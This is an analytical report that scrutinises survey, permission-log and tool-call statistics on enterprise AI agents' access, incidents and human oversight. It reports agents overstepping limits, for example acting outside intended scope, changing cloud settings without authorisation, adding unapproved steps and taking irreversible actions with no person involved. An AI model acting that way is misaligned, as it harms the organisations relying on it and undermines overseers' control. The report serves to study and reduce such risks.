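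| If the missing 39% all answered | Organisations with at least one violation | Organisations with violations at least occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| "Rarely" | 92% | 53% |
| "Often" | 92% | 92% |
| "Don't know" | 53% | 53% |

In the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, Zenity's chief executive said that violations are routine in "9 in 10" organisations. That would be right only if nearly all of the 39% answered "often", which is hard to believe because a press release with scope violations in its headline would almost certainly have included such a striking result. Most of the 39% probably answered "rarely" or didn't know. The headline's "more than half" is safe as a minimum, although "routine" is too strong a word for something that happens occasionally.

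It is unsurprising that only 8% answered "never", because that is hard for a security professional to say about any system. Some who chose it may not have looked.

Scope violations and security incidents are also different events. A thief who logs in with an agent's stolen key causes an incident in which the agent did nothing wrong. The procurement agent's email was a violation, but the company might not have treated it as an incident. The 53% with violations and the 47% with incidents surely overlap, but the summaries don't show by how much. Because the two figures add up to exactly 100%, they could in theory describe separate groups.

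The same survey found that 58% of organisations take five hours or longer to detect and respond to an incident, but only 47% had an incident in the past year. Either only organisations that had an incident answered this question, or at least 11% of all respondents were estimating their times without having had an incident that year.

In Cequence's survey, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope and 29% reported measurable business impact, according to SecurityBrief UK. SecureWorld reports that 36% caught a near-miss before it caused damage, but it describes the 29% and 36% as shares "of those" with a violation. They are almost certainly shares of all respondents, because they add up to 65%. On that reading, 45% of the organisations with a violation suffered measurable harm, and the rest caught the problem before it caused damage.

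### The survey with no harmless incidents

Token Security's result is very different. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), no respondent reported an incident without material business impact. Token Security puts "no material impact" in quotation marks, which suggests that it was an answer option nobody chose.

About 272 of the 418 respondents (65%) had an incident, and none said it was harmless. If even 3% of incidents had been harmless, the chance of that result would be about 1 in 4,000 (0.97^272). Security teams routinely deal with false alarms and harmless slips, so the zero reflects how respondents understood the question more than how dangerous agents are.

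The list of impacts suggests an explanation. The Cloud Security Alliance survey offered at least these five:

| Impact | Share of respondents with an incident | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure or mishandling of sensitive data | 61% | 40% |
| Disruption to business operations | 43% | 28% |
| Incorrect or unintended actions in business processes | 41% | 27% |
| Direct or indirect financial cost | 35% | 23% |
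| Delays to customer-facing or internal services | 31% | 20% |

Almost any agent incident would fit at least one of these categories. Many people would call an unintended action an incident in itself, and "indirect" cost could include the hour an engineer spent investigating it. In the invented shop, the wrong delivery address would count as an unintended action, a mishandled customer record and, once the shop had sent a second frying pan, a financial cost. Respondents may also have left out harmless events when they answered the earlier question about incidents. Either the breadth of the categories or this omission would produce a zero.

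The last column of the table is calculated from the 65% of respondents who had an incident. The impact question must have gone only to them, because the others would have had no impact to report. Coverage of the survey often leaves this out. In an article for Token Security on the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, Simko writes that one in three enterprises reports financial losses, but the figure is 35% of the 65%, or 23% of all respondents, which is fewer than one in four. The download page for the Cloud Security Alliance report makes a different mistake. It claims that 61% of incidents exposed sensitive data, but the 61% is a share of organisations, and a company with ten incidents could report data exposure if only one of them exposed any.

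Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* attributes the incidents to agents, but respondents reported incidents "involving" an agent or workflow, which could include an attack that would have happened anyway.

### Does excess access cause incidents?

Teleport found that organisations with over-privileged AI had an incident rate of 76%, against 17% for those that gave AI only the privileges its task needed. Teleport and Pitts both treat this correlation as causal. Teleport claims in its headline that over-privileged systems "drive" the difference, and Pitts writes that least privilege can cut incident rates by up to 4.5 times, a decrease of nearly 80%.

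The summaries don't give the size of the two groups, but it can be inferred from the overall rate of 59%. If x is the over-privileged share and there were only two groups, then

0.76x + 0.17(1 − x) = 0.59

and x is about 0.71. That makes roughly 146 over-privileged organisations with 111 incidents between them, counting one per organisation, and 59 others with about 10. If Teleport had a third group, these numbers would be wrong.

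The inferred 71% is close to the 70% who said AI has more access than a person in the same role, so Teleport may well have used that answer to sort organisations into the two groups. If so, "over-privileged" means that AI has more access than a person would, rather than more than the task needs, and most organisations in that group said AI had only slightly more.

Chance is a poor explanation for the 59-point gap, which is nearly ten standard errors with groups of this size. The "4.5 times" ratio is much less certain, because it depends on about ten incidents in the smaller group. If two more organisations in that group had reported an incident, the ratio would have been 3.7, and with two fewer it would have been 5.6.

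Suspected incidents may have inflated the difference Teleport found. About 49 of the 121 organisations that reported an incident only suspected one, and a manager who thinks the AI has too much access will suspect one more readily. Even if all 49 were in the over-privileged group, 62 of that group's 146 organisations (42%) would still have had a confirmed incident, compared with at most 17% in the other group. So suspicion can't explain the whole difference, provided the inferred group sizes are about right.

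Reverse causation is harder to rule out. After an incident, a company investigates and often discovers what its AI could reach, so it may report excess access that a company with identical settings but no incident does not. Incidents could also have the opposite effect if companies cut access afterwards and then report that they apply least privilege.

Another problem is that the same person answered both questions, so someone pessimistic about AI may give the pessimistic answer to each. Opinions and experience went together in VentureBeat's survey, where 33% of respondents with an incident or near-miss thought AI-armed attackers were ahead of their defences, compared with 8% of the rest. A similar effect on judgements about access would widen Teleport's gap.

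Another possible explanation is confounding, where a third factor raises both access and incidents. The obvious candidate is how much AI a company uses. In a hypothetical sample of 100 heavy and 100 light users of AI, 80 of the heavy users and 20 of the light users grant broad access. Whatever access they grant, 80% of heavy users and 20% of light users have an incident. Among the 100 companies with broad access, 64 heavy users and 4 light users then have incidents, a rate of 68%. The rate among the 100 companies with narrow access is 32%. Companies with broad access therefore have incidents about twice as often, even though access has no effect on incidents in this example.

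Even that rather extreme example produces a ratio of only 2.1. Confounding would have to be stronger still, or combine with the other biases, to explain the full ratio of 4.5 that Teleport found.

Teleport itself explains another of its results by confounding. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the others. Pitts suggests that confident organisations are more likely to have deployed complex agentic workflows that they haven't yet secured. The same explanation would work for the result on access, since complex workflows usually need more access.

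Industry could matter too. Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) puts the incident rate at 84% in financial services and 79% at companies that sell online software. If those companies also give their AI more access, industry explains some of the effect attributed to access. Teleport reports that access predicted incidents better than industry, maturity or confidence did, but testing each factor separately doesn't remove the influence of the others. Teleport would need to compare banks that grant broad access with banks that don't, and with only 205 respondents, it may not have had enough banks.

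Company size may also affect how many organisations report incidents. In VentureBeat's survey, 63% of organisations with more than 1,000 employees had had an incident or near-miss, against 49% of smaller ones. The sample is small enough that this gap could be due to chance, but larger companies probably do have more incidents if they run more agents.

It is still plausible that broader permissions lead to more incidents, because a model's mistake causes damage only if a system carries it out. Suppose an agent attempts five seriously wrong actions a year. If its permissions allow a quarter of such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). If they allow only one in 25, the chance is 18% (1 − 0.96⁵). These inputs were chosen to produce results near Teleport's figures, so the match is not evidence, but the example shows how two equally error-prone agents could have very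 different incident records.

Broad access also lets a single mistake affect more systems. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of an agent that resolves IT tickets and can also reach the company's cloud console. While trying to fix a fault, it changes settings it wasn't authorised to change. With access only to the ticket system, it could still have written a useless answer, but it couldn't have changed the cloud settings.

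Narrower access doesn't prevent every violation. An agent allowed to write only to customers can still send one customer's details to another. Besides over-permissioned connections, the Cloud Security Alliance lists other causes of violations, including ambiguous instructions, agents adding unapproved steps, and agents drifting from the original intent.

Excess access therefore probably causes some incidents, but 4.5 is not a usable estimate of how many it adds. A better study would count agents' permissions from system records, wait a year, and then compare incidents at companies with similar numbers of agents. That would address reverse causation and avoid relying on one person's opinion for both answers.

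### Companies with confirmed data breaches

IBM, whose products include security software, publishes a yearly study of organisations that have had a data breach. The study excludes organisations that only suspect an incident. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the latest edition is based on interviews tied to 602 breached organisations in 16 countries.

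Many of the study's AI figures do not concern companies' own agents. FM Magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that more than one in four organisations hit by a malicious attack said it was AI-driven. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) names deepfake impersonations and AI-enabled malware as the main types. The attackers used the AI in those cases, and the victims may not use agents. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that half of the breached organisations use agents to hunt for threats, but this figure measures how common defensive agents are.

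Among companies that had an AI-related incident, 92% had inadequate access controls for their AI systems (Joos, 2026, *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). In about one in five, the attackers got in through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. Whether the company ran an open-source or a proprietary model made almost no difference. This fits the view that the connections around a model matter more than the choice of model, though "AI systems" is again a wider category than agents.

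The 92% sounds damning, but it has no comparison group. It would mean little if 92% of companies without an AI incident had poor controls as well. With an assumed share of all companies that lack proper controls, Bayes' rule gives the relative risk:

(0.92 ÷ 0.08) × (share with controls ÷ share without)

IBM's 92% is consistent with either a strong or a weak link between missing controls and AI incidents, depending on how many companies lack controls overall. If 67% lack adequate controls, roughly the share in Cequence's survey that doesn't apply least privilege, companies without them would be about 5.7 times as likely to have an AI incident. If 90% lack them, the ratio would be 1.3, and access controls would look nearly irrelevant.

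The previous edition, IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, suggests that the share without controls may be high. It found that 63% of 600 organisations had no policies for governing AI, and that 97% of those with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls. The fall from 97% to 92% in 2026 isn't good evidence of progress, because the group is small. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that 13% of organisations had a breach related to their AI models in 2025. That is about 78 organisations, of which only two or three had proper controls. If the 2026 group was about the same size, the fall means that about four more companies had them.

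That 13% is also a useful check on opinion surveys such as SailPoint's, which found the same year that agents had taken unintended actions at 80% of companies. The organisations Ponemon studied had all had a data breach, so they should be more accident-prone than most, yet only about one in eight linked a breach to its AI models. That share may have grown as agents have spread. But a data breach requires that information reached someone who shouldn't have it, and most of what respondents call unintended actions, near-misses and suspected incidents would not meet that standard.

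## What permission and identity logs show

Security software can count how much access goes unused, which survey respondents can only estimate. Several companies that sell such software have published counts, mostly from their customers' systems. The largest counts cover people's accounts or non-human identities of every kind, and very few are for agents alone.

### Counting unused permissions

To measure excess privilege from logs, an analyst lists the permissions an account holds, records which ones it exercises over a fixed period, and divides:

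unused share = 1 − used ÷ granted

The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* from Oso, a company that sells permission controls for agents, gives the example of a sales operations manager with eight permissions, including viewing, editing, deleting and exporting sales opportunities. In 90 days she views 15 opportunities and edits three. She has used two of her eight permissions, so 75% are unused.

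Some of the other six may still be needed, for instance for a yearly report or an emergency. If someone uses a permission on one random day each year, a 90-day window will miss it about three times in four (1 − 90 ÷ 365). A longer window catches more of these cases, but it also includes permissions that people used months ago and no longer need.

The answer also depends on what counts as one permission. Oso treats "view opportunities" as a single permission, so someone who looks at one opportunity out of 500 has used all of it. Oso's separate measure, resource access, is the share of available records that users opened. If users opened 10 of the 500, resource access is 2%.

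This second measure pools everyone's activity. In another of Oso's examples, 150 employees open 4,000 of a company's 50,000 customer records, or 8%. If they split those records evenly with no overlap, each employee opens about 27, or 0.05% of all the customer records. The pooled figure can therefore greatly understate one person's excess access.

### What Oso and Cyera found

Oso ran its study with Cyera, a data security company. They analysed 3.6 billion application permissions held by 2.4 million workers, an average of 1,500 each, over 90 days. Oso reports these results, except for the export figure, which comes from *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, a post by its chief executive.

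| Result | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions that went unused | 96% | All permissions granted |
| Permissions that went unused among people who did anything in the application | 83% | Permissions available to them |
| Sensitive records that workers opened | 9% | Sensitive records within their reach |
| Workers who can change or delete sensitive data | 31% | All workers |
| Workers who can export sensitive data | 13% | All workers |
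| Workers who can reach regulated data (personal, financial or health records) | 13% | All workers |

All six results describe people. One edition of the report defines a "user" as a person, a service or an AI agent, so the data may include some software, but the report gives no separate result for agents.

The 96% figure is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the study. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and those workers exercised 17% of their permissions. If that were true of every application, workers would have used about 0.7% of all permissions (4% × 17%), not 4%. A few busy applications, such as email, could explain the difference. At the 17% rate, active users would need to hold about 24% of all permissions for the total to reach 4% (0.04 ÷ 0.17).

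On those numbers, about four-fifths of the unused permissions belong to people who never used the application. Someone who connects an agent to an application probably uses that application, so the 83% figure is more relevant to agents than the 96%.

Cyera also writes that 13% of the workforce can access regulated data and 31% can modify or delete it, which is impossible because modifying or deleting data requires access to it. Oso applies the 31% to sensitive data, a wider category, which makes more sense.

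Oso's conclusion that workers have ten times the access they need doesn't follow from the 9%, which measures only what they opened. A support employee doesn't know in the morning which customers will call, so she needs access to many records that she never opens.

In Salesforce, a widely used program for managing sales and customers, a single permission, "Modify All Data", lets its holder read, change and delete every record the company keeps there. Cyera found that most organisations gave about 5% of their Salesforce users administrative access, but several gave it to nearly 30%. An agent using one of these administrator accounts would be far more dangerous than one with a hundred unused permissions to view reports.

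Microsoft (2021) collected data from risk assessments at over 150 organisations and found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) is therefore wrong to call its study the first empirical measurement of how enterprise access is used. Microsoft looked at cloud services and Oso at business applications, so their similar results add some support to each other. But the companies behind both studies sell security products, and Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, had promised his team that he would shave his head if people turned out not to have far more access than they use.

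### From people to agents

Oso and Cyera argue that people leave nearly all their permissions unused, that companies give agents the same permissions, and that agents will use them. Their study measured only people's use of permissions.

The rest of the argument holds only if the agent inherits the person's full permissions. Oso claims that most companies set agents up this way by default, but in Aembit's survey only 31% of respondents had any agents working under a person's identity. Even an agent that does work under a person's identity can have much less access than that person if its token is restricted or its tool has few functions.

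As supporting evidence, Oso cites a finding by CyberArk, another identity security company, that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged access controls to agents as to people. But having the same controls doesn't mean having the same permissions, since a company could make agents and employees follow the same approval rules while giving the agents a tenth of the access. Oso presents equal treatment as a danger, whereas Smith (2026), in *Businesses at Work 2026*, Okta's report on its customers, treats it as a goal and worries that only 32% of organisations secure agents as rigorously as employees.

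An agent's share of excess permissions depends heavily on whether it inherits its user's access. Suppose an employee with 1,500 permissions, the average in Oso's study, sets up an agent for a task that needs ten. If the agent inherits all of them, 1,490 are excess, or 99%. If she gives it a token with 12 permissions, two are excess, or 17%. The 96% figure is a poor estimate of the agent's excess in either case.

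Oso's claim that agents "will exercise every capability available to them" is harder to accept. Oso contrasts workers who open 9% of records in 90 days with an agent that opens 100% in seconds, but labels the comparison illustrative, not a direct finding. An agent that drafts replies has no obvious reason to try deleting a project, though it might if it misreads an instruction or an attacker plants one in a message. Records of tool use are better evidence of what agents do.

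The study supports the narrower conclusion that copying an employee's permissions to an agent will almost certainly give it more than the task needs. Neray's advice to give agents only a fraction of their users' permissions is therefore sensible even if most agents behave well.

### Is excess privilege 97% or 9%?

Entro Security, which sells software for managing non-human identities, has published two reports with very different figures for excess privilege. The reports are easy to confuse because the first, published in September 2024, has "2025" in its title.

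Entro Security (2024) announced in a press release that 97% of non-human identities have excessive privileges. The report it was announcing, *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (Entro Security, 2024), instead says that 90% of tokens have excessive permissions. NHI Management Group, which publishes material on non-human identities, says that 100% of the environments audited had at least some identities with too much access. All three figures could be right, since an identity can have several tokens and an environment can have thousands of identities.

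Entro's report doesn't define "excessive". A later Entro blog post, *NHI Threats & Mitigation Part 2*, refers to privileges beyond what an identity's intended function requires. Someone must have judged what each function requires or inferred it from use. The report also combines data from Entro's customers with survey answers and other organisations' publications, so readers can't tell what the 97% is a percentage of.

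The second report, *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure* (Cabra, 2025), covers over 27 million non-human identities in the first half of 2025. It found that nearly 9% of identities in Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, had more access than they used, a much lower figure than the first report's.

The 97% and 9% figures, a year apart, measure different things, so they don't show an improvement. According to Help Net Security's *Secrets are leaking everywhere, and bots are to blame* (2025), the 9% were identities with access to services they never used. An identity that had used each of its services once could therefore be left out of the 9%, even if it had a hundred unused permissions in each service.

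That test is lenient. Help Net Security reports that 62% of the AWS identities in the same data did nothing in the previous 90 days. Under Oso's method, all of those identities' permissions would be unused, so at least 62% of the identities would count as having excess privilege, about seven times as many as under that test.

Both the 97% and the 9% cover AI agents together with backup jobs, websites and other software. The newer report's most useful figure is probably the 5.5% of AWS identities that have full administrator privileges. Administrator status is a recorded setting, so counting it doesn't require guessing what each identity needs. Some of those identities may well need the status, but few tasks that a company would give an agent require it.

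### Old and abandoned credentials

Entro's 2024 press release also states that organisations do not replace the credentials of 71% of non-human identities within the recommended time, and that 91% of former employees' tokens remain active. Entro Security's *NHI Threats & Mitigation Part 3* adds that 40% of the secrets (keys, passwords and tokens) Entro identified were idle, meaning they still worked but nobody used them.

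The 71% depends on whose recommendations Entro applied, since one company might recommend replacing a key every 30 days and another every year. A company may also keep a former employee's token active on purpose. If the monthly payroll job uses the token, for example, the company needs to move the job to another account before revoking it.

The newer report gives the identities' ages, which are less open to interpretation. Nearly half of the active identities were over a year old, 7.5% were between five and ten years old, and one in a thousand had existed for over a decade. Because fewer than half were over a year old, the median age was at most a year. That is young compared with the employees Cabra contrasts them with, whose median tenure is 3.9 years.

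The age of a secret matters more than the age of the identity that uses it. An eight-year-old account with a key issued last night is safer than a new account with a key copied from an old project. Help Net Security reports that 2.3% of active secrets were over ten years old, long enough for copies to have ended up on several successive laptops.

Veza (2025), another identity security company, found that 38% of all accounts in its data were dormant. It also found that 824,000 accounts, or 8%, had no human owner in the HR systems, which implies a total of about 10 million accounts. The two groups may overlap, and both include accounts that belonged to people as well as to software.

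GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that by 2026 organisations had still not revoked 64% of the valid leaked secrets from 2022. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked credentials, but its result rests on whether a key still works, which requires no judgement about whether access is excessive. Someone else may have had a copy of these secrets for four years.

### Why the ratios differ so much

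Vendors often report the number of non-human identities per person. Veza reports 17, and Entro reports 144. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, reports 109 in its *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026). A post on a Gartner forum gives a range of 25 to 50.

| Source | Non-human identities per person | Where the figure comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veza | 17 | Customers' systems | Workloads, service accounts, API keys, bots, tokens, automation tools and certificates |
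| Gartner forum post | 25 to 50 | No method given | API keys, service accounts and tokens |
| Entro Security, 2024 | 92 | Customers' systems, surveys and industry reports combined | Service accounts, API keys and application tokens |
| Palo Alto Networks | 109 | Survey answers | Service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens, workload identities and AI agents |
| Entro Security, 2025 | 144 | Customers' systems | Bots, service accounts and automation tools |

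Companies with similar lists in the last column can still count the same program in different ways. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and 1,000 programs, and each program has one service account, two keys and a certificate. The ratio to employees is 10 to 1 if the firm counts programs, and 40 to 1 if it counts every account, key and certificate.

The 109-to-1 ratio is an average of survey answers, not telemetry. Vanson Bourne, a market research company, surveyed 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers for Palo Alto Networks in March and April 2026. The ratio includes 79 AI agents per person. Without them it is 30 to 1, which is within the range in the forum post.

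Palo Alto Networks' figure of 79 agents per person is very hard to believe. At that rate, a firm of 250 people would have 19,750 agents. Gravitee's respondents averaged 36.9 agents per firm, and its later estimate implied about 84, which is still less than one two-hundredth of 19,750. Perhaps some of Palo Alto Networks' respondents counted every chat session or every copy of an assistant as a separate agent, and others guessed.

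In the same Palo Alto Networks survey, 96% of respondents said that people in their organisations have access far beyond what their roles require. Readers could easily confuse this figure with Oso's 96%, which is a share of permissions and comes from logs.

Entro's ratio of non-human identities to people rose by 57% in a year, from 92 to 144, while the number of non-human identities grew by 44%. If both figures described the same companies, the number of people would have fallen by 8% (1.44 ÷ 1.57 = 0.92). It seems more likely that Entro's mix of customers changed, in which case part of the ratio's increase comes from comparing different companies.

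Veza's ratio is also suspicious, because it is 17 to 1 in both the May 2024 and December 2025 releases. Both releases also give 16.5% as the share of permissions that belong to deactivated or inactive users. Either both figures stayed the same for 19 months or Veza reused them.

Counts of permissions vary as much as counts of identities. Veza found an average of 96,000 permissions per identity, 64 times Oso's average of 1,500 per worker. Veza may count access to each folder or record separately, whereas Oso counts each type of access once.

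Even an accurate ratio of non-human identities to employees would be a poor measure of risk, because access is unevenly spread. Veza found that 0.01% of non-human identities control 80% of all cloud permissions. On average, each of those identities holds at least 40,000 times as many permissions as one of the others. A company with 17 non-human identities per employee could therefore be at greater risk than one with 144, if one of its agents uses a powerful identity and none of the other company's agents do.

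### Logs about agents themselves

GitGuardian has the clearest count of credentials meant for AI tools. It searched public code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share software, for MCP configuration files. These files list the MCP servers an AI application should connect to, often with the credentials to log in. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique credentials that anyone on the internet could have copied, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid.

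Some of the other 91% may be expired keys or made-up examples, but others may be working passwords for systems that an outsider can't reach to test.

GitGuardian attributes part of the problem to official setup guides, which often tell developers to put keys directly in the configuration file. Developers who follow these instructions expose their keys when they publish the project.

The harm a thief could do depends on the type of key. Of the valid secrets GitGuardian found, 19.2% are Google API keys and another 34% are keys for three web search and scraping services (Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search). A thief with a search key can mostly just run up the owner's bill. PostgreSQL connection strings are more worrying. They make up 14% of the valid secrets, or roughly 300 working database logins. Each could open a customer database or an empty test project, and GitGuardian's count doesn't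 separate the two.

Many public projects on GitHub are hobbies, so the 2,117 keys aren't all from businesses. But businesses keep most of their code private, and GitGuardian found that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain hardcoded secrets. The public count probably misses most of the credentials that companies have left in MCP files.

GitGuardian also found 1,275,105 leaked credentials tied to AI services, up 81% in a year. This larger number is less informative about what agents can access, because many of these keys let someone use a language model at the owner's expense but don't necessarily give access to the owner's email or customer records.

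Using data from Okta's own platform for November 2024 to October 2025, Smith reports that the number of service accounts under central management grew by 650%. That may be good news, because the accounts could have existed for years without central management. The report's figures on agents, including the 91% of organisations that use them, come from a separate survey of 261 executives.

BeyondTrust, another identity security company, announced a 466.7% annual rise in AI agents on its customers' systems. Lagonsin (2026), in *BeyondTrust warns of 467% rise in enterprise AI agents*, adds that some organisations run over 1,000 agents. Without the number of customers and a starting count, the percentage can't be interpreted, because a rise from 3 agents to 17 would give the same figure as a rise from 3,000 to 17,000.

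None of these reports applies Oso's method to agents, although it would work in much the same way.

### Whose systems the logs cover

Apart from GitGuardian's search of public code, most of these counts come from customers of security companies. Oso and Entro both acknowledge that their customers are not typical, and both think other companies do worse. Neray thinks the gap at the average enterprise is "almost certainly worse", and Cabra expects many more administrator identities at companies that pay less attention to the problem.

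This is plausible, because a company that pays for access control presumably cares about it. But companies also buy security software after a bad audit or a break-in, and those companies may have had more excess access than most. Large, old organisations are also likely customers, and they have had decades to accumulate accounts. A 12-person bakery with three applications has no budget for such a product and little need for one.

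Oso's customers may also be unusual in how they manage permissions. According to Oso, they have some of the most advanced authorisation systems on the market, but they deliberately grant broad permissions so that employees can work without interruption. The advanced systems would tend to lower the share of permissions that go unused, while the broad grants would tend to raise it, so the 96% can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum for companies in general.

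The large samples don't solve this. Workers at the same company usually get their permissions from the same few profiles, so 100,000 workers at one company provide much less independent evidence than 100,000 at different companies. A single retailer could noticeably raise the overall unused share by giving half a million shop assistants accounts in an application that only its head office uses.

Security companies could test part of the bias with data they already have, by comparing each customer's permissions on the day it connects its systems with its permissions a year later. A large fall would suggest that established customers have less excess access than they did when they bought the product. Finding out how new customers compare with companies that never buy such a product would still take a random sample.

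Measurements of agents will have another bias, because a log can't show which permissions an agent used unless the agent has its own identity or the system records the agent's name alongside the user's. The first good measurements of agents' unused permissions will therefore probably come from the organisations that manage agents best. They will leave out agents on shared accounts, which are likely to have some of the most excess access.

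## What records of agents' tool use show

Records of tool calls show what agents did, and sometimes whether a person was involved, whereas permission logs show what agents could do and surveys show what people think they do. Language model providers hold many records of tool calls, because every call starts as output from their models.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API for its Claude models, which thousands of customers use to build agents. It also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent for writing software. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it sees the API calls only one at a time.

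### How Claude classified a million calls

Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from reading customers' data, so they had Claude classify the tool calls. Claude considered the customer's standing instructions to the agent and the conversation up to each call, and could answer that the context didn't reveal enough to classify it.

| Claude's judgement | Share of calls | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
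| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% | 799,000 |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% | 729,000 |
| The action appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% | 8,000 |

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could do substantial harm. Anthropic didn't set criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgement, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing kinds of calls. For example, calls that showed patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, and calls that deployed fixes to live websites averaged 3.6.

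Going by the table, 27% of calls (about 270,000) had no apparent human involvement, and 20% (about 200,000) had no apparent safeguard. Calls with neither matter most for measuring unsupervised authority, and they could make up between 0% and 20% of the sample, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

Anthropic's staff checked some of Claude's classifications by hand, using internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Many transcripts contain text that a person wrote even though nobody is steering the agent, for instance when a program passes users' messages to Claude for moderation. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

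This makes 270,000 a low estimate of the calls that involved no person. If Claude was wrong about one in ten of the calls it labeled as involving a person, the estimate rises by 73,000, and the share of calls without a person rises from 27% to 34%. The one-in-ten error rate is an assumption, used only to show how sensitive the figure is to such errors.

In a footnote, Anthropic calls the 80% an upper bound on calls with "direct human oversight". The 80% includes agents whose only safeguard is restricted permissions, so the 73% is a tighter upper bound. But even the 73% requires much less than approval, since "in some way" could describe someone who typed a request and then didn't watch what the agent did.

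The transcripts can also miss human review. If an agent prepares refunds through the API and a clerk later approves each one in the shop's own software, Anthropic can't see the approval. It also can't see every permission check in a customer's systems. So the 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the transcripts, but the share of actions that a person reviews at some stage could be higher.

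The sample also weights agents by how many calls they make, so a coding agent that edits files 300 times counts 300 times as much as an agent that makes one payment. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. The sample therefore provides little information about the typical agent in a payroll department, for example, and it leaves out agents built on other companies' models.

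### Irreversible actions without a person

There is no good reason to assume that people were just as likely to be involved in irreversible actions as in others. Without that assumption, multiplying the 27% by the 0.8% doesn't show that 0.2% of calls, or about 2,200, were irreversible and had no person involved.

Anthropic published totals for irreversible calls and for calls made without a person, but not their overlap, so the number of irreversible calls made without a person could be anywhere from none to about 8,000. It could be close to zero, since many companies might make an employee approve every email to a customer. But most of the irreversible calls might instead come from agents that send messages automatically, like the group of calls in the sample that sends meeting reminders and has an average autonomy score of 7.6. If such agents made all the irreversible calls, nearly all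 8,000 could have happened without a person.

Some of those calls may not have done anything. Anthropic can't tell whether an agent's cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

The 0.8% is also a rate per call, not per job, and agents often make many calls to complete one job. At that rate, a job with 100 calls would include 0.8 irreversible actions on average. The real distribution is surely uneven, with most coding jobs having none and some email agents having dozens.

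A reversible call can still be harmful. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record changes no data, but the disclosure can't be undone. Claude also judged each call separately, so it could miss a loss that builds up over many small edits.

### Tools that change things

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied the tools available to agents rather than the calls agents made. The dataset contains 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, from 19,388 public MCP servers. Most of the servers came from GitHub and the rest from Smithery, an online registry of MCP servers.

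Stein used a Claude model to sort the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, analyse data. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a bank balance or an inbox. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

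| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads, Stein's measure of use. Among servers published by registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Labeling errors could shift these shares by several points but are unlikely to explain a rise this large unless the model's errors changed a lot over time.

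Most of the growth came from general tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. These matter more for permissions than single-function tools because they can let an agent do nearly anything a logged-in user can.

However, the package registries in the study count installations, not tool calls, and a developer who installs a server may use it ten thousand times or never. The counts also exclude remote servers and ready-made connectors inside chatbots, which don't need a download. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, to download figures, and warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

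Stein's result also depends on counting each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, because registries count downloads of servers, not of individual tools. If a browser server has one tool for reading pages and nine for actions such as clicking and typing, each installation adds nine uses of action tools and one of a perception tool, even if the agent only reads. Part of the rise to 65% could therefore come from the popularity of servers that bundle many action tools.

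Servers mainly for software development and other IT work received 90% of downloads, although only 67% of published tools are for such work. On Smithery, which has some data on actual use, the share was about 80%. The registries in the study serve programmers, so some skew towards software is to be expected.

This method can't find private tools. A bank that connects an agent to its payment system has no reason to publish the connection on GitHub, so the most powerful business tools are probably missing from the data. Stein found rapid growth in public tools for handling money, with the number of servers able to make payments rising from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

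The 65% doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of calls are irreversible. Stein's definition counts saving a file as an action, even though a programmer can usually restore the old version. An action tool also grants no permission by itself. For example, a payment tool can't pay anyone until somebody connects it to an account.

### Harder tasks have less human involvement

Anthropic found apparent human involvement in 87% of API calls on minimally complex tasks, such as editing a line of code. On highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), the share was 67%.

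Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who let agents do more alone. Claude's tendency to infer that a person is involved when none is could also distort the comparison if it happens more often with simple tasks.

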